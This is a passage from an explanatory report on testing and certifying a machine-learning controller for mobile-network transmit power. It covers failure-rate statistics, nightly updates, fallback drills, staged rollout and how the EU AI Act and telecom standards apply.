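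| What happens outside the training range? | Late readings, failed neighbours, sudden crowds | Performance in those cases, and whether the monitor reacts | It does worse than 20 watts and no alarm sounds |
| How large is the avoidable loss? | Search for the worst conditions | The largest loss found so far | Throughput is over 10% below the best alternative |
| Can learning produce a bad version? | Repeat the nightly update on many sequences of days | How often the procedure fails | A bad version passes the nightly check |
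| Does it work with other controllers? | Groups of cells, with every other xApp active | Conflicts and oscillation | Power keeps swinging after conditions settle |
| Does service recover from overload? | Cause an overload, then remove it | Recovery time | Service is not normal after 5 minutes |
| Is the explanation right? | Use it to predict new decisions | Its accuracy in each kind of condition | Under 95% are right and approval relies on it |
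| Can something else take over? | Unannounced drills | Whether the fallback and the staff are ready | The fallback fails, or staff need over 10 minutes |

### Range, deadline and unfamiliar conditions

The stated operating range has to cover combinations of conditions. If there are five conditions, such as the number of phones and the distance to the nearest cell, and each has four levels, there are 1,024 combinations. The training data could include every level of every condition and still contain only 300 of those combinations.

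Engineers can easily test whether decisions meet their deadlines, but they can also easily misjudge the results. If 99.9 percent of decisions arrive on time, the 1,000 cells still get one late decision every second. Engineers should therefore expect late decisions in normal operation. They can delay some on purpose and check that the software discards them and keeps the cell's last setting.

Engineers have to test both the policy and the monitor that triggers the fallback under conditions outside the training range. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence classification-based equivalent bandwidth control* (Narteni, Muselli and colleagues, 2023) tests a monitor for controllers with readable rules. The controller sets the capacity available to a queue of traffic. At each step, learned rules decide whether to raise the capacity by a fixed percentage, lower it or leave it unchanged. The monitor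 compares how often each rule applies in operation with how often it applied in training.

For example, three rules might apply in 50, 30 and 20 percent of cases during training, but in 20, 30 and 50 percent during operation. The absolute differences between these shares add up to 0.6, a clear sign of shift even if every measurement is within its usual range. In simulations, such distances tended to reveal shifts of any size, while another measure, mutual information, seemed to reflect how large the shift was. An operator could use the distance to raise an alarm and mutual information to judge how serious the shift is.

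Engineers can measure the xApp's regret in unfamiliar conditions by comparing its performance with that of the fixed 20-watt setting, a hand-written rule and last month's version. If a neighbouring cell fails and the xApp delivers 60 megabits per second where the fixed setting delivers 90, the xApp has avoidably lost a third of the throughput. Engineers can use adversarial searches like those of REGUARD and CCLab to look for the conditions where this gap is largest.

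### How much evidence a rare failure needs

A test without failures does not show that failures are impossible. If each decision fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* decisions all succeed is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ *e*^(−*pn*)

If a system fails at rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent decisions falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3. Engineers who see no failure in 3/*p* decisions can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*. If the rate were higher, at least 95 percent of such tests would have included a failure.

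To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, engineers need 3 million decisions without a failure. The xApp makes 1,000 decisions a second, so this takes only 50 minutes. If one decision fails, they need 4.7 million in total, and if two fail, they need 6.3 million.

These figures come from the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard formula for the highest failure rate compatible with a test result. Narteni and colleagues used the same bound to calculate that their controller needed 3,000 samples, or about 3.3 hours of simulation. That was enough to choose a model with adequate accuracy, but it would be far too little to rule out rare failures. Even a perfect score on 3,000 samples supports only a failure rate below one in 1,000, and at that rate the xApp would make a bad decision every second.

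The 50-minute test also proves much less than it seems to, because the xApp's decisions are not independent. A cell's conditions hardly change from one second to the next, so if one decision is good, the next probably is too. If conditions last about ten minutes, the test covers five separate periods in each of 1,000 cells, or 5,000 in total. With no failures, it supports the claim that fewer than about one period in 1,700 contains a failure. Even that claim is too strong, because neighbouring cells share the same weather and crowds, so their periods are not independent either. A test run on a Tuesday afternoon also provides no evidence about how the xApp would perform at a stadium on a Saturday night.

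Outages matter more to an operator than single bad decisions. Engineers can apply the same calculation to outages by measuring time in cell-years (one cell running for one year). To support a claim of fewer than one outage per 10 cell-years, they need 3 × 10 = 30 cell-years without an outage. The 1,000 cells accumulate that in 11 days.

This again assumes that cells fail independently. If cells that share the same conditions fail together in groups of 50, the 1,000 cells provide only as much evidence as 20 independent ones, and the operator would have to wait a year and a half.

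### What a daily update does to the evidence

Even if cells fail independently, showing that a version of the xApp meets the target would take 11 days without an outage, but each version is replaced after one day by a new one with no record. In that day, a version accumulates 2.7 cell-years of service. If there is no outage, that supports a rate below 1.1 outages per cell-year, which is 11 times the target.

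Eleven days without an outage are still evidence about the update procedure. They suggest a low average outage rate across the 11 versions it produced, and across later ones if conditions stay similar. But the average can be low even if an occasional version is very bad. If one daily update in 100 produces a bad version, the chance of getting at least one in a year is 97 percent.

To support the claim that daily updates produce less than one bad version in ten years, engineers would need about 11,000 independent updates with no bad versions, which would take 30 years. They therefore have to run most of these updates in simulation. They should vary the order of the simulated days as well as their content, because a policy that trains on a quiet holiday week may get worse at handling crowds.

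Each new version also needs an automatic check before it goes into service. If a simulator takes 10 seconds per scenario, 100 copies can run 288,000 scenarios in eight hours. If there are no failures, that is evidence that the failure rate is below about one in 96,000, but only for scenarios that the simulator generates in the same way. Engineers should add real incidents to the scenarios and keep some scenarios out of training, or the xApp may learn to pass the check without becoming safer.

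The check should compare each new version with the last one that went through the whole assessment, as well as with the previous night's version. If it made only the second comparison and accepted versions up to 0.5 percent worse, performance could fall by 26 percent over 60 nights without a single rejection. The operator should also keep the fully assessed version ready to reinstall, since Lu and colleagues list rollback among the things that learned radio controllers need in practice.

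Updating the model less often would make its robustness easier to assess. A version that stays in service for a month accumulates 82 cell-years of operation across the 1,000 cells, so the operator can learn something about the version it is using. Daily retraining would have to improve performance enough to justify losing that evidence, and in the Puffer video trial it brought little benefit.

### Neighbouring cells and recovery from overload

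The xApp's decisions for different cells can conflict, because a decision for one cell affects its neighbours. Suppose a phone receives a signal of 10 units from its own cell, 4 units of interference from other cells and 1 unit of noise, so the ratio of signal to interference and noise is 10/5 = 2. If only the phone's own cell doubles its power, the ratio rises to 20/5 = 4. If all the cells double their power, the interference doubles too, so the ratio rises only to 20/9, or about 2.2, and the network uses twice as much transmit power for a very small gain.

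A test in one cell would make raising the power look much better than it is. Engineers have to test groups of neighbouring cells, with the xApp controlling all of them. They also have to run every other xApp that will be active, with realistic delays, and check whether power settles after conditions stop changing.

A new version of the xApp may also interact differently with programs that haven't changed. Almohammedi and colleagues describe an architecture that checks proposed changes from slower control programs for incompatibilities before they reach the live network. The nightly check of the xApp could likewise test it for incompatibilities with the current versions of the other programs.

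Recovery needs a separate test because a metastable failure can persist after its cause is gone. On a testbed, engineers can switch off a busy cell so that its phones move to neighbouring cells and overload them, then switch it back on and time the return to normal service. They should try outages of different lengths, such as one minute, ten minutes and an hour, because the network may recover from a short overload but not from a longer one.

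The nightly update adds another risk because, if an outage lasts all afternoon, the xApp trains on that afternoon's data. Engineers should run the update on data from such a day, then test the resulting version on an ordinary day. If it performs badly, the operator can exclude outages from the training data or cancel the update after any day that had one.

### Checking the explanation and rehearsing a takeover

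Assessors can test an explanation's fidelity by asking engineers to predict the xApp's decisions in new situations, including rare ones, from the explanation alone. If all 60 of 60 predictions are correct, the result supports an accuracy above 95 percent. Supporting the same accuracy separately for normal traffic, crowds, failed neighbours, late readings and overload would take 60 correct predictions for each, or 300 in total.

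An operator can still deploy an xApp whose explanation fails a test if the operator relies on power limits and a fallback that work whatever the policy does. But the operator should not use a wrong explanation as a reason to approve the xApp or loosen its limits.

Drills test whether the fallback and the staff are ready. When all 1,000 cells switch to 20 watts at once, some double their power and others halve it, so interference changes across the whole network. Engineers should test the switch in a small group of cells first, then in larger groups, including at busy times. Staff should practise taking over manually while the xApp's software isn't responding, because that is when they are most likely to need to.

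It would take 60 successful drills, or five years of monthly drills, to support a claim that takeovers work more than 95 percent of the time. An operator could complete 60 trials in two months by automatically switching a different group of cells to the fallback every night. Manual drills are too disruptive to repeat that often. A few can reveal a missing password or an unclear instruction, but they can't establish that a takeover will nearly always work.

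### From simulation to live traffic

All of these tests can begin without involving customers' phones. *NSF Workshop on Measurements for Self-Driving Networks* (Feamster, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), a workshop report, describes how machine-learning tools typically reached working networks at the time. Engineers collected data, trained a model offline and evaluated it in simulation or emulation. They then ran it on a testbed, or on the live network without letting it change anything. Finally, they gradually increased its share of the traffic.

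| Method | What is real | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The policy, and sometimes recorded traffic | Anything the simulator leaves out, such as software faults |
| Emulation or testbed | Network software, and sometimes radios | Large numbers of cells, real users, rare events |
| Digital twin | Recent measurements that keep the model up to date | Errors in the model, and conditions it has not met |
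| Shadow operation | Live measurements, software and timing | The effects of the controller's own actions |
| Staged rollout | Everything, in part of the network | Rare or seasonal events, and failures that involve every cell |

Almohammedi and colleagues point out that a digital twin can become inaccurate through modelling errors, out-of-date calibration or changes in interference and traffic. Engineers can check the twin by using it to predict the results of power changes they have already made on the live network. If those predictions are typically wrong by 5 percent, the twin cannot show that a new version improves throughput by 3 percent.

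In shadow operation, the controller receives live measurements and makes decisions, but the network doesn't carry them out. This is a safe way to find late decisions, software crashes and conditions outside the training range. However, it doesn't close the control loop. Suppose the xApp has a fault that makes it lower the power by 1 decibel every second. In shadow operation, the old controller keeps the cell at 40 watts, so every log entry shows a harmless suggestion to go to about 32 watts. On the live network, the xApp would cut the power to the minimum of 10 watts within about six seconds.

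A staged rollout tests how the controller responds to the effects of its own actions on the live network. For the xApp, groups of neighbouring cells are a better choice than cells scattered across the country, which would reveal little about interference between cells that the xApp controls. Similar groups that keep the old controller provide a comparison, so that a quiet week is not mistaken for an improvement.

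The early stages provide little evidence about outages. Running the xApp in 10 cells for a week and then in 100 cells for two weeks adds up to only 4 cell-years. Even if no outages occurred, the operator could not rule out a rate that would cause about 740 outages a year in 1,000 cells. The xApp also updates itself about 20 times during those three weeks, so the version that goes into all 1,000 cells differs from the one that started in the first 10. The operator could avoid this by freezing the xApp during the rollout and switching on learning later as a separate change with its own rollout.

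Researchers outside large companies often can't test learned models on working networks. In *Special Issue on The ACM SIGMETRICS Workshop on Measurements for Self-Driving Networks*, Gupta, Durairajan and Willinger list uncertainty about how to do this safely as one of four fundamental limitations in the field. This helps explain why so much of the published evidence about learned controllers comes from simulators and testbeds.

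### When to assess the controller again

It makes more sense to repeat each test when an event could have invalidated its result than to repeat the whole assessment on a fixed schedule. Repeating everything daily would be impossible, and a yearly assessment could leave a serious change unexamined for months.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary nightly update | The automatic check |
| New reward, inputs, neural-network design or training method | The whole assessment |
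| Nightly version differs too much from the last fully assessed one | The whole assessment |
| New or updated xApp on the same cells | Tests with other controllers, and recovery |
| New hardware or software for the RAN controller | Timing and fallback |
| More live hours outside the stated range | Range, unfamiliar conditions and explanation |
| Outage, near miss or unexplained switch to the fallback | Every test that should have revealed the problem, with the incident added |

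Some of these events happen outside the team that runs the xApp. Another supplier may update its program, or a different department may replace the servers. The operator therefore needs someone who hears about such changes in time and has the authority to switch the xApp to its fallback until the tests are complete.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure. Whether these requirements apply to the xApp depends on whether it is a safety component.

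*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, redefined a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI systems that serve only non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the high-risk category narrowly. They list AI that optimises a network or predicts its load as not high-risk, but a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre is high-risk because it directly protects people and the building. The rule covers only operators that an EU country has officially identified as critical. Under the guidelines, companies deciding whether a system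 is a safety component should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. Adding human involvement does not in itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

Under this draft, the xApp most likely falls outside the high-risk category, as do ordinary link adaptation and congestion control. Emergency calls are the strongest reason for doubt. If the xApp wrongly lowered the power and left a village without coverage, someone might be unable to call an ambulance, and a lawyer could argue that this endangers health. However, phones can often make emergency calls over another operator's network. The draft is not binding and dates from May, before the EU adopted the amendment. The European Commission also notes that its examples are not exhaustive and may change.

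A base station is also a radio product, and EU product rules sometimes require an outside body to assess such products. The amendment clarifies that an assessment required solely because of radio spectrum or electromagnetic interference does not make the product's AI high-risk, as long as health and safety are unaffected.

If the xApp did count as high-risk, Article 14 of the AI Act would require its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Oversight measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. People must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it safely, as far as is appropriate. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each power setting. Fixed limits, a tested switch to 20 watts and trained staff would be a reasonable way to comply, though no court or regulator seems to have ruled on a controller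 this fast.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Providers of systems that keep learning must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A controller that narrows its own training data has a similar feedback loop, although it is unclear whether Article 15 would treat its actions as "biased outputs".

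Article 43 allows a high-risk system to keep learning without a new legal assessment if the provider specified the changes in advance and documented them in the original assessment. Daily updates could therefore stay within the law for years. The legal approval would carry over to each new version, but the 30 cell-years of data from an earlier version provide little statistical evidence about a new one that behaves differently.

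None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The amendment delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products that fall under EU safety rules, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, operators must already manage security risks and report significant incidents, whether or not they use AI.

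### Standards and the cost of compliance

Technical standards cover parts of the assessment. The O-RAN Alliance's specification for machine-learning workflows requires engineers to train and test a model before they deploy it, even if it uses reinforcement learning. Recommendation Y.3172 from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) describes a sandbox, separate from the live network, for training and testing models. Under RFC 9743 from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), designers of a new congestion control algorithm should evaluate whether it avoids congestion collapse and how it affects existing traffic. This applies to both hand-written and learned algorithms.

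Lu and colleagues match safety, robustness, explainability and runtime checks for learned radio controllers to specifications from three standards bodies, the O-RAN Alliance, 3GPP and ETSI. They also connect them to certification at Open Testing and Integration Centres, laboratories that test open RAN equipment, but find a gap in common benchmarks. The standards do not appear to set a maximum outage rate for learned controllers or specify how much evidence a daily update needs, so operators have to decide both.

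People disagree about whether the legal requirements are worth the burden of complying with them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment is mostly cosmetic and only gives more time. In the amendment, the European Union acknowledges that late standards and delays in setting up national assessment systems made compliance harder than expected, but it aims to simplify the rules without reducing protection. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, interprets the draft guidelines as treating AI in infrastructure as high-risk only in narrow circumstances.

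If that narrow reading holds, the law will add little cost for most learned network controllers, and Raposo's objection will matter more in other fields. The technical evidence is expensive whether or not a law requires it. In their 2019 report, Feamster and colleagues expected operators to demand more proof of safety when handing important decisions to more complex models.

An operator can reduce the work of assessing each update by giving the controller less freedom. If the controller can set transmit power anywhere from 10 to 40 watts, the worst combination of settings could lower a phone's signal-to-interference ratio by about 6 decibels compared with the fixed 20 watts. If the operator allowed only 15 to 25 watts, the largest drop would be about 2.2 decibels, whatever any future version learned. The xApp could then save at most a quarter of the transmit power instead of half. But a bad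 version would do far less damage, so the operator could accept weaker evidence about each update.
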